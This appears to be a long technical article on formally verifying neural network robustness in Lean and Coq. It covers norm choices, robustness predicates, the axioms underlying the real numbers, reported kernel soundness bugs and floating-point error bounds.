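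*How do I use the default norm for EuclideanSpace?* (Lin, 2025) describes a subtler version of this problem. Lin's lemma was about Euclidean space, but a function in it returned ordinary vectors, so Lean used the maximum norm for ‖x‖. Lean accepted the mixture because the two types were equal by definition at the time and differed only in their norms. Etienne Marion advised converting the vectors explicitly with `toLp 2` and mentioned an upcoming change that would block the mixture. Mathlib now defines the Euclidean copy of the vector type as a separate structure (*The WithLp type synonym*), so using an ordinary vector in place of a Euclidean one causes a type error, but the default norm for ordinary vectors is still the maximum norm.

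A Lean formalisation that stores images as matrices must choose a norm. Mathlib's *Matrices as a normed space* sets no default because several norms are natural. One of them, the operator norm, measures how much a matrix can stretch a vector, whereas robustness theorems usually concern pixel-by-pixel distance.

Despite its name, Mathlib's `Euclidean.dist` may not give the usual Euclidean distance. Wieser (2022), in *What is docs#euclidean.dist?*, asked whether it gives 5 as the distance from (0, 0) to (3, 4). Floris van Doorn replied that it need not, and that its distance from 0 to 1 could be any positive number. The function first maps the space to a standard Euclidean one, and that map may not preserve lengths. It is meant to supply a smooth distance, for which the scale is irrelevant.

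In Coq, the library MathComp-Analysis extends MathComp with real analysis. The maximum is the default for pairs there too: MathComp-Analysis' *Library mathcomp.analysis.prodnormedzmodule* defines the norm of a pair as the larger of its components' norms. A user can also write either distance out in full. For row vectors x and c, this looks as follows:

```
forall i, `|x 0 i - c 0 i| <= eps                (* maximum norm *)
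Num.sqrt (\sum_i (x 0 i - c 0 i) ^+ 2) <= eps    (* Euclidean norm *)
```

The library's own `ball c eps`, in MathComp-Analysis' *Module mathcomp.analysis.normedtype_theory.normed_module*, is an open ball, so it excludes points at distance exactly eps. Those points can matter for robustness. The small network from earlier, with scores max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁), answers class 1 throughout the open maximum-norm ball of radius 0.4 around (0.9, 0.1), but the closed ball also contains (0.5, 0.5), where the two scores are equal.

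### Four robustness predicates

A predicate is a condition that is true or false of its arguments. Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*, collected four predicates that researchers use, sometimes without stating them, when they train and verify networks. Let f be the network, c the centre and y the label that the dataset gives to c. Each predicate sets a condition for every x with ‖x − c‖ ≤ ε:

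| Predicate | Condition on every x in the ball |
|---|---|
| Classification robustness, CR(ε) | Class y has the highest score in f(x) |
| Standard robustness, SR(ε, δ) | ‖f(x) − f(c)‖ ≤ δ |
| Lipschitz robustness, LR(ε, L) | ‖f(x) − f(c)‖ ≤ L‖x − c‖ |
| Strong classification robustness, SCR(ε, η) | The score of class y in f(x) is above η |

In Lean, classification robustness under the maximum norm could be:

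```
def ClassRobust {n m : ℕ} (f : (Fin n → ℝ) → (Fin m → ℝ))
    (ε : ℝ) (c : Fin n → ℝ) (y : Fin m) : Prop :=
  ∀ x, ‖x - c‖ ≤ ε → ∀ j, j ≠ y → f x j < f x y
```

Strong classification robustness comes from training, where the condition "has the highest score" is awkward because it is not differentiable. Strong classification robustness implies classification robustness only in some circumstances. Suppose the network ends in softmax, so its scores are positive and add up to 1. If class y scores above 0.5, the other classes together score less than 0.5, so y has the highest score. With a threshold of η = 0.4, however, class y could score 0.42 while another class scores 0.55. Casadio and colleagues therefore recommend a threshold above 0.5.

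Without softmax, another class can score higher than y even when y's score is high. The implication therefore does not cover the networks in the experiments, which end in a function that clips each score to the range from −100 to 100 because verifiers such as Marabou cannot handle softmax.

Lipschitz robustness compares each x only with the centre, whereas the Lipschitz property in a mathematical library is stronger because it compares every pair of points in a region. For example, a function that equals 0 for inputs up to 0.1 and 0.05 for larger inputs satisfies Lipschitz robustness around 0 with L = 1, but no single L works for all pairs of points on opposite sides of the jump.

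### From a Lipschitz bound to a fixed class

Lipschitz robustness implies standard robustness with δ = Lε. For any x in the ball, the output moves by at most L‖x − c‖, and ‖x − c‖ is at most ε. The Lean proof is as short:

```
theorem lip_to_std {n m : ℕ} (f : (Fin n → ℝ) → (Fin m → ℝ))
    (c : Fin n → ℝ) (L ε : ℝ) (hL : 0 ≤ L)
    (h : ∀ x, ‖x - c‖ ≤ ε → ‖f x - f c‖ ≤ L * ‖x - c‖) :
    ∀ x, ‖x - c‖ ≤ ε → ‖f x - f c‖ ≤ L * ε := by
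  intro x hx
  exact (h x hx).trans (mul_le_mul_of_nonneg_left hx hL)
```

The hypothesis `hL` lets the proof multiply both sides of an inequality by L without reversing it. The proof assumes the bound itself as the hypothesis `h`, and computing a valid L for a real network is a much larger task.

Standard robustness fixes the class if the winner at the centre leads by enough. Suppose class i beats every other class j at c by more than 2δ, and the outputs stay within δ in the maximum norm. In the worst case, the score of i falls by δ and the score of j rises by δ:

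f(x)ᵢ ≥ f(c)ᵢ − δ > f(c)ⱼ + δ ≥ f(x)ⱼ

Class i therefore still has the highest score at x. A lead of exactly 2δ would allow a tie. With the Euclidean norm on the outputs instead, a lead of more than √2 · δ is enough, because two scores cannot both move by the full δ.

This argument can fail to prove robustness even when it holds. Under the maximum norm, the small network has L = 2, because x₁ − x₂ changes by up to 2ε when each coordinate moves by ε. Its scores at (0.9, 0.1) are 0.8 and 0. The argument requires 0.8 > 2 · 2ε, so it works for radii below 0.2, although the class is fixed for every radius below 0.4. At ε = 0.3, the scores change by as much as 0.6, so δ cannot be smaller than that. The class is still constant, because the first score never falls by 0.6 while the second rises by 0.6.

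The implication from Lipschitz to standard robustness also has no converse. The function

g(x) = ReLU(1000x) − ReLU(1000x − 1)

is a network with two ReLUs. It rises from 0 to 1 between x = 0 and x = 0.001 and is constant on either side. Around the centre 0 it satisfies SR(1, 1), since its output never moves by more than 1. If the converse held, g would also satisfy LR(1, 1), but at x = 0.001 the output has moved 1,000 times as far as the input.

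Casadio and colleagues make the stronger claim that a model can satisfy standard robustness without satisfying Lipschitz robustness for any L. This can happen with functions in general. For example, the binary step function, which jumps from 0 to 1 just above zero, does this when the ball is centred at 0. But a network made of affine and ReLU layers always satisfies Lipschitz robustness for some L, because it has finitely many linear pieces and therefore a largest slope.

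Neither standard robustness nor classification robustness implies the other. In an example from Casadio and colleagues, a network gives an unclear image a 51% chance of being a 7. If a slight change to the image lowers this to 49% and the answer becomes 9, classification robustness fails, but the output has changed little enough to satisfy standard robustness. If the change instead raises the 51% to 91%, the class is still 7, but the output has changed too much for standard robustness to hold.

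Their experiments show the same independence. They used networks with one hidden layer of 30 neurons, trained on pictures of clothing or traffic signs, and checked 200 test images with ε = 0.1, δ = 10 and L = 10 under the maximum norm. After training for Lipschitz robustness, standard robustness held throughout the ε-ball for 100% of the clothing images and 97% of the traffic signs, but classification robustness held for only 34% and 4.5%. With δ = 10, standard robustness guarantees that the class stays the same only where the winning score exceeds every other score by more than 20.

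None of their networks satisfied Lipschitz robustness around any image. They conclude that this property is very hard to guarantee, but their parameters also made it much stricter than standard robustness. With L = 10 and ε = 0.1, the outputs may change by at most 1, whereas standard robustness allowed a change of up to 10.

### A proposition, not a test

The Lean definition of `ClassRobust` has type `Prop` (a proposition) rather than `Bool` (a computed truth value). A program cannot prove the proposition by testing inputs, because "for every x" ranges over infinitely many vectors of real numbers, but a single counterexample would refute it.

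Restricting the inputs to images that a computer can store still leaves too many to check one by one. *Proving Neural Network Robustness*, a tutorial for the specification language Vehicle, uses ε = 0.005 with pixel values between 0 and 1. If each pixel has 256 possible levels, it can stay the same or move one level up or down within that radius. A 28-by-28 image can then have up to 3⁷⁸⁴ variants, or about 10³⁷⁴.

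Random sampling gives a misleading estimate of robustness over an epsilon-ball. When Casadio and colleagues drew random points from the balls, standard robustness held at 100% of them and strong classification robustness at more than 98%. But for slightly smaller networks with ordinary training, Marabou proved standard robustness for at most 0.5% of images and classification robustness for at most 1.5%. A gradient-based attack finds bad inputs much more often than random sampling does, but failing to find one doesn't prove that none exist.

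### When a proved predicate misses its purpose

*False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, by Afzal, Gupta and colleagues, gives the usual definition of robustness, in which every image in the ball must receive the same class as the centre. Under this definition, a network that classifies every image as "3" is robust everywhere, and a proof can succeed around an image that the network misclassifies. Vehicle instead requires every image in the ball to receive the class that the dataset gives for the centre. Since the centre is in the ball, the predicate fails if the network misclassifies it.

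Casadio and colleagues prefer to compare with the network's own output, at least in training, because a condition on the true label mixes accuracy with robustness. For a safety argument, people usually want both. A proof of the usual definition gives the same guarantee when combined with a proof that the network classifies the centre correctly, which takes a single evaluation.

The definition must also cover ties, because when two classes share the highest score, the predicted class depends on how the program breaks the tie. Vehicle's specification requires the labelled class to score strictly more than every other class, so a tie counts as a failure and the theorem holds under any tie-breaking rule. If it used ≥ instead of >, a network that outputs zero for every class would count as robust for every label.

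#### Units and valid inputs

The meaning of ε depends on the pixel scale. If pixels range from 0 to 1, ε = 0.005 allows a pixel to move by slightly more than one of 255 steps. If they range from 0 to 255, the same ε allows about a two-hundredth of a step, so the ball contains no other image that a camera could produce. Many networks also receive pixels that a separate program has rescaled, so a radius in the network's units differs from one in the image's units. Cordeiro and colleagues call this mismatch between a problem and its numerical encoding the embedding gap. They want the specification to include the conversion and a compiler to translate the property into the network's units, which Vehicle already does.

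An ε-ball around an image with black pixels contains points with negative pixel values. If 500 of the 784 pixels are exactly 0, valid images make up at most 1/2⁵⁰⁰ of the ball's volume. A network can fail the predicate because of inputs it will never receive. Vehicle therefore requires the right class only for perturbed images that satisfy `validImage`, the condition that all pixels lie between 0 and 1.

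This repair can fail silently if the units are also wrong. Suppose the dataset stores pixels from 0 to 255 and the centre has a pixel with the value 200. No image within 0.005 of the centre is valid, so the requirement applies to no images and the predicate is true for every network and label. Proving a short lemma that each centre is a valid image rules this out.

Categorical inputs cause a related problem. Cordeiro and colleagues give the example of a yes-or-no input encoded as 0 or 1. Specifications commonly allow the whole interval from 0 to 1, including meaningless values such as 0.97, because listing the permitted values separately makes verification require much more computation as the number of categories grows.

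#### From listed images to all images

Vehicle's tutorial verifies robustness within an epsilon-ball around each image in a file and reports a separate result for each. Images the network receives in use will usually lie outside all of these balls. People accept this limitation because nobody has a mathematical definition of "realistic image", so they commonly use small regions around the training examples instead.

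Requiring classification robustness around every possible image is too strong, because only a network that gives every image the same class can satisfy it. With pixels between 0 and 1, any two images are at most 1 apart in the maximum norm. For ε = 0.1, any image can therefore be changed into any other in ten steps of at most 0.1, with every intermediate image valid. No step can change the class, so the two images must have the same class.

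Cordeiro and colleagues point to confidence-based robustness as an alternative. It covers all inputs but lets the class change near a decision boundary, where the network's confidence is low. One way to prove such a property is with a Lipschitz bound L that holds for every pair of inputs. Wherever the highest score exceeds every other score by more than 2Lε, no input within ε gets a different class. The property is hard to state for automatic tools because it compares two runs of the network, which the standard query format for verifiers cannot express without special tooling.

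#### Balls that cross a true boundary

Sometimes the correct class changes inside the ball. If the dataset contains a 7 and a 9 at distance 2ε or less, the point halfway between them lies in both balls, and classification robustness requires the network to classify it as both a 7 and a 9. No network can do this, so an axiom asserting classification robustness for all the training images would be inconsistent.

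For this reason, Casadio and colleagues advise avoiding both classification predicates and using standard or Lipschitz robustness, which only limit how fast the output changes. These definitions are less clear, though. People can judge whether two images look alike, but it is hard to say what it means for the output probabilities to move at most twice as far as the pixels.

Afzal and colleagues measured how often the problem occurs. They ran the verifier αβ-CROWN on networks that classify handwritten digits (MNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10), and examined the counterexamples, which are nearby images that received a different class. They then ran the counterexamples through other networks, nine for digits and thirteen for photographs, and counted the new class as acceptable if about 30% of those networks assigned it. On one digit network with ε = 0.03, the new class was acceptable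 for 48 of 695 counterexamples (6.9%). On one photograph network, it was acceptable for 12 of 615 (2%).

They then checked these cases by eye and found that the poll had missed many. After correction, they counted 79 of the 695 digits (11.4%, although the article gives 12.86%) and 35 of the 615 photographs (5.7%).

Their repair replaces the single label with the set of labels the poll accepts for the centre. Every image in the ball, including the centre, must receive a label from this set. On the same digit network, the share of unreasonable complaints fell to 22 of 682, or 3.2%, and the number of images proved robust rose from 294 to 307. The new predicate is weaker, since a network may label a clear 9 as a 4 if the set for that image contains both. Because the set comes from other trained networks, a proof assistant would have to take it as given.

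## Axioms behind the real numbers and analysis

The robustness predicates above quantify over vectors of real numbers, and most real numbers have no finite description. A library can either declare a type R and state the laws of the reals as axioms, or construct R from the rationals and prove those laws. Constructing the reals assumes much less, but it still needs axioms of logic to produce the real numbers used in ordinary analysis.

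### From seventeen axioms to three in Coq

Coq's standard library began with a list. An older Coq file called Raxioms opens with the axiom that r₁ + r₂ = r₂ + r₁ and continues in the same style. The Coq documentation for a neighbouring file, RIneq, counts 17 such laws and notes that they determine the reals up to isomorphism, so any two types that satisfy them have the same structure:

- eight laws of addition and multiplication;
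- the distributive law, and 1 ≠ 0;
- four laws about <;
- `total_order_T`, which for any x and y gives an answer to whether x < y, x = y or x > y;
- `archimed`, which puts an integer just above every real number;
- `completeness`, which gives a least upper bound to every nonempty set of reals that has an upper bound.

VincentSe (2019), in *Prove the completeness of real numbers from logical axiom sig_not_dec*, turned completeness into a theorem, and Coq's developers merged the change that August. The remaining axioms were those of logic and those describing R as a quotient, a type in which different representations of the same number count as equal. In the last step, which the Rocq release notes for version 8.11 (November 2019) credit to Vincent Semeria, R became a type that the library constructs using three axioms that do not mention real numbers.

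The construction represents a real number by the set of all rationals below it, called a Dedekind cut. In Rocq's *Library Stdlib.Reals.ClassicalDedekindReals*, a cut is a function f from rationals to true or false. If f is true at a rational, it must be true at every smaller one. It must be true for some rationals and false for others, and there must be no largest rational at which it is true. For √2, f(q) is true when q is negative or q² < 2.

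Functional extensionality is the axiom that two functions are equal if they agree on every argument. Without it, two cuts could agree at every rational and still count as different real numbers. The other two axioms, `sig_forall_dec` and `sig_not_dec`, each supply a value that records which of two alternatives holds, so a definition can branch on that value.

If a property P can be decided for each natural number, `sig_forall_dec` gives either a number for which P fails or a proof that P holds for all of them. Mathematicians call this the limited principle of omniscience, because a program would have to test infinitely many cases. The library uses it to turn a sequence of approximations to x into a cut. A rational q lies below x exactly when some approximation exceeds q by more than its own error, and the axiom gives either such an approximation or a proof that none exists.

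`sig_not_dec` states that every proposition is either false or impossible to refute. Completeness requires this axiom because any property can define a set of reals. Whether q is an upper bound of such a set is not always a question about a sequence of natural numbers, so `sig_forall_dec` is not enough to decide it.

Rocq's *Library Coq.Reals.Rdefinitions* hides this construction from the rest of the library behind a module signature. The word `Axiom` still appears there, but in a signature it marks a statement that the implementation has to prove. Searching the source for `Axiom` is therefore misleading, whereas `Print Assumptions completeness` correctly lists only the three logical axioms. The change kept the old names and statements, so most older proofs depend on fewer axioms once recompiled, without any editing.

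### The other systems

Mathlib and Isabelle/HOL construct the reals from Cauchy sequences, which are sequences of rationals whose terms get arbitrarily close to one another. Apart from the basic rules of each logic, the systems have these axioms:

| System | Axiom | In words |
|---|---|---|
| MathComp-Analysis | Functional extensionality | Functions that agree on every argument are equal |
| MathComp-Analysis | Propositional extensionality | Propositions that imply each other are equal |
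| MathComp-Analysis | Indefinite description | A proof that some x has a property yields such an x |
| Lean | `propext` | Propositions that imply each other are equal |
| Lean | `Classical.choice` | A proof that a type has an element yields an element |
| Lean | `Quot.sound` | Related elements become equal in the quotient |
| Isabelle/HOL | Functional extensionality | Functions that agree on every argument are equal |
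| Isabelle/HOL | Excluded middle | Every proposition equals True or False |
| Isabelle/HOL | Hilbert choice | An operator picks an x with a given property, if one exists |
| Isabelle/HOL | Infinity | Some type has infinitely many elements |

The rows for Lean and MathComp-Analysis omit excluded middle because it follows from choice and extensionality. Lean's list stays the same for more advanced mathematics. On Reservoir, Lean's package index, a project on Erdős's unit distance problem lists exactly these three axioms for its main theorem.

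MathComp-Analysis differs in that its theorems hold for any type with the structure of the real numbers, so that structure is a hypothesis. The theorems would be vacuous if no such type existed, but Coq's standard reals provide one. Daggitt and colleagues connect MathComp-Analysis to the standard reals to prove concrete numerical inequalities, because the Coq tool they use, CoqInterval, works on the standard reals. A proof that combines the two depends on both sets of axioms.

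By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, none of these systems can prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent. Logicians therefore prove that a system is consistent if set theory is. They interpret types as sets and propositions as true or false, and every axiom above holds under that interpretation. Ordinary set theory is enough for Isabelle/HOL. Coq and Lean have an endless hierarchy of types whose elements are themselves types, so the usual argument also assumes inaccessible cardinals, which are infinite sets too large for the ordinary axioms to produce. Mario Carneiro gave such an argument for Lean 3 in a 2019 thesis. These results cover the logic on paper, not the program that implements it.

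### Comparing real numbers

Networks run into these axioms immediately. Suppose someone defines ReLU with a test:

relu(x) = if x < 0 then 0 else x

In constructive mathematics, every definition must correspond to a procedure, so a real number is a procedure that returns a rational approximation to within any requested error. If x is −0.3, an approximation with error 0.1 shows that x is negative. But if x is exactly 0, no approximation rules out that x is a very small negative number, so a test for whether x is negative never finishes.

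No algorithm can decide, for every constructive real number, whether it is negative. For any computer program, let x be −2⁻ᵏ if the program stops after exactly k steps and 0 if it runs forever. Running the program for n steps determines x to within 2⁻ⁿ, so x is a valid constructive real number. Deciding whether x < 0 would decide whether the program stops, which Turing proved no algorithm can do for all programs.

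The formula max(0, x) needs no such test. If a rational q is within 2⁻ⁿ of x, then max(0, q) is within 2⁻ⁿ of max(0, x), because

|max(0, q) − max(0, x)| ≤ |q − x|.

If a rational number q approximates a real number x, then max(q, 0) approximates ReLU(x) to within the same error. Comparing q with 0 takes finitely many steps, so ReLU(x) can be approximated without knowing the sign of x.

Defining `relu` as `Rmax 0 x` instead of with `if` still uses the axioms, because Coq's standard library defines `Rmax` by testing which argument is larger. Evaluating a piecewise affine function by searching for a polyhedron that contains x uses them too. Even the claim that the two pieces of ReLU cover the line, meaning that every x satisfies x ≤ 0 or x ≥ 0, has no constructive proof.

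Choosing the class with the highest score raises the same problem, but no formula like max(0, x) helps. With two classes, the answer jumps from 2 to 1 as the first score overtakes the second. If the scores are tied, a procedure must still return a class after reading finitely many approximations, and those approximations also fit scores for which that class is wrong. A constructive classifier can be guaranteed only to return a class whose score is within some δ > 0 of the highest. Near a tie, it may return different classes for different approximations to the same scores.

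A robustness theorem can avoid computing which class has the highest score. The Lean predicate `ClassRobust`, defined earlier, requires that the score of class y exceed every other score.

Other definitions need exact tests on real numbers. *Taming Differentiable Logics with Coq Formalisation* (Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues, 2024) formalises several ways of translating a logical specification into a function for training a network. In the four translations based on fuzzy logic, the general formula for "e₁ = e₂" divides by e₁ + e₂, so the definition treats e₁ = −e₂ as a separate case. Another translation, STL, defines "and" separately for the cases where the smallest value is negative, positive or zero.

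Classical axioms justify all these definitions, but they do not provide a procedure for computing results. When Coq evaluates a test that depends on `sig_forall_dec`, the calculation stops at the axiom because it has no code to run. Reviewing VincentSe's change, Hugo Herbelin remarked that such axioms make the library's use of "decidable" disputable. In computability theory, "decidable" means that a program always finds the answer.

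Vehicle's compiler must therefore separate tests a proof assistant can evaluate from statements it can only reason about. In an example from Daggitt and colleagues, a function returns 0 or 1 depending on whether x ≤ 0. The compiler exports this test as a Boolean because the condition of an `if` must be one. It exports "for all x, the network's output is at least this value" as a proposition because the proof assistant has no definition of the network to evaluate. If a user puts a "for all" inside the condition of an `if`, the compiler reports an error.

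### Working with rationals instead

Comparing two rational numbers takes finitely many steps, so it needs no extra axioms. Vehicle's export to Agda uses rationals because Agda's standard library has no standard representation of the reals.

Using rationals instead of reals loses little for a ReLU network. Every finite floating-point weight is rational, and sums, products and maxima of rationals are rational, so the network sends rational inputs to rational outputs. Because the network is continuous, a proof that f(x) ≤ 1.25 for every rational x in a box with rational corners extends to every real x in the box. A strict bound, f(x) < 1.25, also extends, because a ReLU network with rational weights reaches its maximum over such a box at a rational point.

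Daggitt and colleagues state that the export is sound only if the network contains no transcendental operations such as tanh. The number e^q is irrational for every rational q except 0, so no function from rationals to rationals can be the exponential function. The same is true of tanh. If q ≠ 0 and tanh(q) = r were both rational, then

e^(2q) = (1 + r) / (1 − r)

would be rational as well, which is impossible. An Agda axiom about a tanh network would therefore describe a function other than the network. Someone could replace tanh by a rational approximation, but would then have to prove how far the approximation changes the network's output.

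The rationals also lack most limits, which rules out much of the theory of differential equations. Daggitt and colleagues used Coq with MathComp-Analysis to verify a model of a medical device whose network chooses doses of the antibiotic vancomycin. The proof has about 1,200 lines and uses roughly 20 lemmas about exponentials and logarithms and 25 about derivatives.

Imandra supports more than rational arithmetic but less than full analysis. It reasons about the reals as a real closed field, an ordered field in which every positive number has a square root and every polynomial of odd degree has a root. It calculates with the real algebraic numbers, which are the real roots of polynomials with rational coefficients. These include √2, and a program can always compare two of them. Imandra's standard libraries do not include exp, ln, limits or derivatives. Daggitt and colleagues suggest defining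 exp and ln as sequences of rationals with a computable guarantee of how fast they converge.

### Foundational axioms and borrowed theorems

`Classical.choice` is a foundational axiom, meaning that it can be neither proved nor refuted from the rest of Lean's logic. A convenience axiom is a textbook theorem assumed to save the effort of formalising its proof. Work on generalisation has assumed Pinsker's inequality in this way, which relates two measures of how far apart probability distributions are. Coq's 17 laws of the reals were also convenience axioms, since Dedekind had published a construction of the reals in 1872.

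`Print Assumptions` lists foundational axioms and convenience axioms in the same way, but they carry different risks. Only a few foundational axioms are in common use, and logicians have studied them for decades. A convenience axiom may be one person's transcription of a theorem, used in a single project, and omitting a condition from the theorem can make the axiom false.

For example, someone formalising training might assume as an axiom that ReLU has a derivative at every real number. Its slope is 0 to the left of zero and 1 to the right, so a derivative at zero would have to equal both. The axiom therefore implies 0 = 1, from which any statement can be proved. George and colleagues avoid this by including explicit side conditions for functions such as ReLU in their theorem about derivatives.

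Trying to prove a convenience axiom would expose a mistake of this kind. A successful proof would leave readers fewer axioms to judge, without weakening the theorems that depend on the proved statement.

### True axioms that contradict a logic

An axiom can be true in ordinary mathematics and still contradict the logic of a particular proof assistant. Coq's *critical-bugs.md* records a case involving the real numbers. The library in versions 7.3.1 and 7.4 made equality of reals decidable and included an axiom of description, which turns a proof that exactly one object has a property into that object. At the time, the definition of a type in Coq's universe `Set` could quantify over all types in `Set`, including the one being defined. Hugo Herbelin and Benjamin Werner found that allowing such definitions was inconsistent with the axioms. In October 2004, the developers disallowed these definitions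 and kept the axioms.

Another conflict went unnoticed for much longer. Coq's library of sets contained propositional extensionality, which was incompatible with the kernel's termination check from version 6.1 until October 2014. The contradiction uses a proposition T whose only constructor takes a function from False to T. Both T and "False implies T" are provable, so propositional extensionality makes them equal. A recursive function on T can then take its argument apart, use this equality to convert the component back to type T, and call itself on the result. The termination check treated the result as smaller than the original argument, so it accepted the function even though the recursion never ends, which allowed a proof of False.

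The developers fixed this by tightening the termination check. With any earlier version, the axioms of MathComp-Analysis would have been inconsistent, even though mathematicians routinely use the same principles. Whether a library's axioms are consistent therefore depends on the version of the kernel. The record also includes a false axiom about floating-point comparison in versions 8.11.0 to 8.11.2.

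### Kernel bugs

A kernel bug can let users prove false statements, as a false axiom can, but it doesn't appear in any list of axioms. Red Hat (2026) describes such a bug in Rocq's termination check. A recursive function could pass itself to a second recursive function, which called it on a value that was not smaller than the original argument. This let a user define a type equal to its own negation and prove False without axioms, plugins or unsafe settings. `Print Assumptions` reported the proof as "closed under the global context". Rocq 9.2.0 fixed the bug.

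OSV's *CVE-2026-72714* describes a separate fault in which Rocq stopped enforcing a constraint that keeps types from containing themselves. This again allowed a proof of False that `Print Assumptions` did not flag. The advisory listed no fix, although Red Hat recorded updated Fedora packages against the bug in October 2026.

Lean had two kernel bugs in July 2026, which attackers could exploit in different ways. Patrick Hulin found one with the help of the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the Lean 4.32.1 release notes (2026), exploiting it required a malicious program in the same process as the kernel, and such a program could already use simpler attacks. The comparator tool, which checks proofs from untrusted authors, was not affected.

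The other bug was that the kernel failed to check some parameters of nested inductive types, such as a tree whose branches form a list of trees. This allowed the bogus disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an AI-assisted proof that Ramana Kumar published on July 25. According to an account quoted in Tildes' *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a small proof of False on July 28, and Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour after the report.

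This bug could get past comparator. The Lean 4.32.2 release notes (2026) add that nanoda, an independently written checker, did not have the same bug. It had an unrelated one, and Kumar's proof exploited both. A second checker protects well against accidents, because two programs seldom make the same mistake, but less well against someone who can search for a separate flaw in each. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* notes that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle too.

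For people who prove properties of networks in good faith, errors in calculation are a greater concern than contrived types. A robustness proof can involve a huge number of arithmetic operations, and Coq has fast evaluators for this. Coq's record lists a fault in versions 8.10.0 to 8.10.2 that made every calculation with BigN, a library for large numbers, wrong on 32-bit machines. Another fault, present from version 8.5 to 8.16.0, made the evaluator that compiles to native code compare the wrong parts of some expressions. Rechecking a proof with the separate checker coqchk would have avoided both faults, because coqchk doesn't use the affected evaluators. However, a large calculation can take much longer that way.

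## Floating-point arithmetic and the hardware that runs it

The theorems above treat a network as a function on real numbers, but the programs that run networks use floating-point numbers, usually 32-bit ones. Only about four billion of those exist, so almost every step of a calculation has to round. A theorem about the exact network applies to the program only if someone also bounds how far rounding can move the outputs.

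### Rounding one operation

A 32-bit floating-point number has a sign, 24 significant binary digits and an exponent. Neighbouring numbers between 1 and 2 are 2⁻²³ apart, and the gap doubles at every power of two. Above 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, the gap is at least 2, so the format has no odd integers there. Under IEEE 754, the standard that most processors follow, a basic operation such as addition normally returns the available number closest to the exact result.

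Proofs rarely track which number that is. They use a simpler model, which Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, applies to neural networks. If ∘ is addition, subtraction, multiplication or division and the result does not overflow, the computed result is

fl(x ∘ y) = (x ∘ y)(1 + δ) + η

for some δ and η with |δ| ≤ u = 2⁻²⁴ ≈ 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ and |η| ≤ 2⁻¹⁵⁰. The values of δ and η depend on x and y, but a proof needs only their limits. The term η is there for products and quotients smaller than 2⁻¹²⁶, where the available numbers are evenly spaced and the relative error can be large. For sums and differences, η is zero. In 64-bit arithmetic u is 2⁻⁵³, and in 16-bit arithmetic it is 2⁻¹¹.

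Each rounding error is small relative to the result of its own operation, but it can be large relative to the result of a later subtraction. The small network from earlier computes x₁ − x₂ on the input (0.51, 0.50). The nearest 32-bit number to 0.51 is about 0.5099999905, and 0.50 is exact. The subtraction adds no further error, but the score is 0.0099999905 instead of 0.01, a relative error of 16u.

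### Rounding in a whole layer

Each neuron computes a dot product, w₁z₁ + … + wₙzₙ. Every term goes through one multiplication and at most n − 1 additions, so it picks up at most n factors of the form 1 + δ. Together they change the term by a relative amount of at most

γₙ = (1 + u)ⁿ − 1 ≤ nu / (1 − nu),

where the last step needs nu < 1. Leaving out the tiny terms near zero, the error of the dot product satisfies

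|computed − exact| ≤ γₙ · (|w₁z₁| + … + |wₙzₙ|).

For a 28-by-28 image, n = 784 and nu is about 4.673 × 10⁻⁵, so the factor nu/(1 − nu) is about 4.7 × 10⁻⁵. If all pixels lie between 0 and 1 and no weight exceeds 0.1 in absolute value, the sum of absolute values is at most 78.4 and the error is at most 0.0037. In a single-layer network without biases, rounding therefore cannot change the order of two scores if one leads the other by 0.0074.

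The bound is relative to the sum of absolute values, so when large positive and negative terms cancel, the result can be close to zero while the permitted error stays the same. The actual error is usually much smaller than this worst-case bound because roundings go up about as often as down.

### What breaks the bound

The model assumes that nothing overflows. The largest finite 32-bit number is about 3.4 × 10³⁸, and a result beyond it becomes infinity. Dividing infinity by infinity, or subtracting it from itself, gives NaN ("not a number"). Softmax can produce NaN even with ordinary scores. If a program computes e¹⁰⁰ directly for a score of 100, both that value and the sum it is divided by overflow to infinity, so the quotient is NaN. Subtracting the highest score from every score first avoids the problem and doesn't change the result in exact arithmetic.

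NaN can also cause logical errors in specifications, because every ordering comparison with it is false. With real numbers, "class y beats every other class" is equivalent to "no other class scores at least as much as y". If y's score is NaN, the first statement is false and the second is true, so a tool that searches for a class scoring at least as much as y would find none and report the network robust. For the same reason, a program that computes ReLU as "if x > 0 then x else 0" turns NaN into an ordinary 0.

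The result of a floating-point sum also depends on the order of the additions. Evaluated from left to right in 32-bit arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0, because 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴, while 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1. A graphics processor (GPU) splits a long sum among many threads, and the order can depend on the hardware, the software library and the number of inputs processed together. The bound with γₙ holds for any order, since it already allows n roundings on every term, but a proof that the program returns one particular number applies only to the order it assumes.

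Some fast convolution routines do more than reorder operations. They replace the dot products with a different formula, which needs its own error analysis. Some programs also replace very small results with zero, which in 32-bit arithmetic means those below 2⁻¹²⁶ in magnitude. Murray found that TensorFlow does this in both 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic and offers no supported way to turn it off. In 32-bit arithmetic, this raises the limit on η from 2⁻¹⁵⁰ to 2⁻¹²⁶, and additions can incur this error as well.

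### Formal models in Coq and Lean

Coq has several libraries for this kind of reasoning. One is Flocq, which Sylvie Boldo and Guillaume Melquiond presented in 2011. As George and colleagues explain, Flocq separates the format, which determines which real numbers are available, from the rounding function, which maps each real number to an available one. A floating-point addition is then an exact addition followed by rounding, so we can reason about it using real analysis. Flocq also has a bit-level model that includes infinities and NaN, with theorems that the model's finite results are correctly rounded.

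VCFloat automates the error analysis of a fixed formula. The user gives a range for each variable, and the tool inserts a δ and an η for every operation, checks that nothing overflows, and bounds the total error. This approach suits a short formula in a controller better than a dot product of arbitrary length.

LAProof, a Coq library by Kellison, Appel and colleagues from 2023, covers vectors and matrices of any size. Murray's proofs use its result for the product of a weight matrix W and a vector z:

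fl(Wz) = (W + ΔW)z + η

Each entry of ΔW is at most γₙ times the corresponding entry of W in absolute value. So, apart from the tiny vector η, the computed result is exactly what slightly different weights would have given, although ΔW varies with z. This has been proved by hand for every order of summation, but the Coq proof covers only the sequential order.

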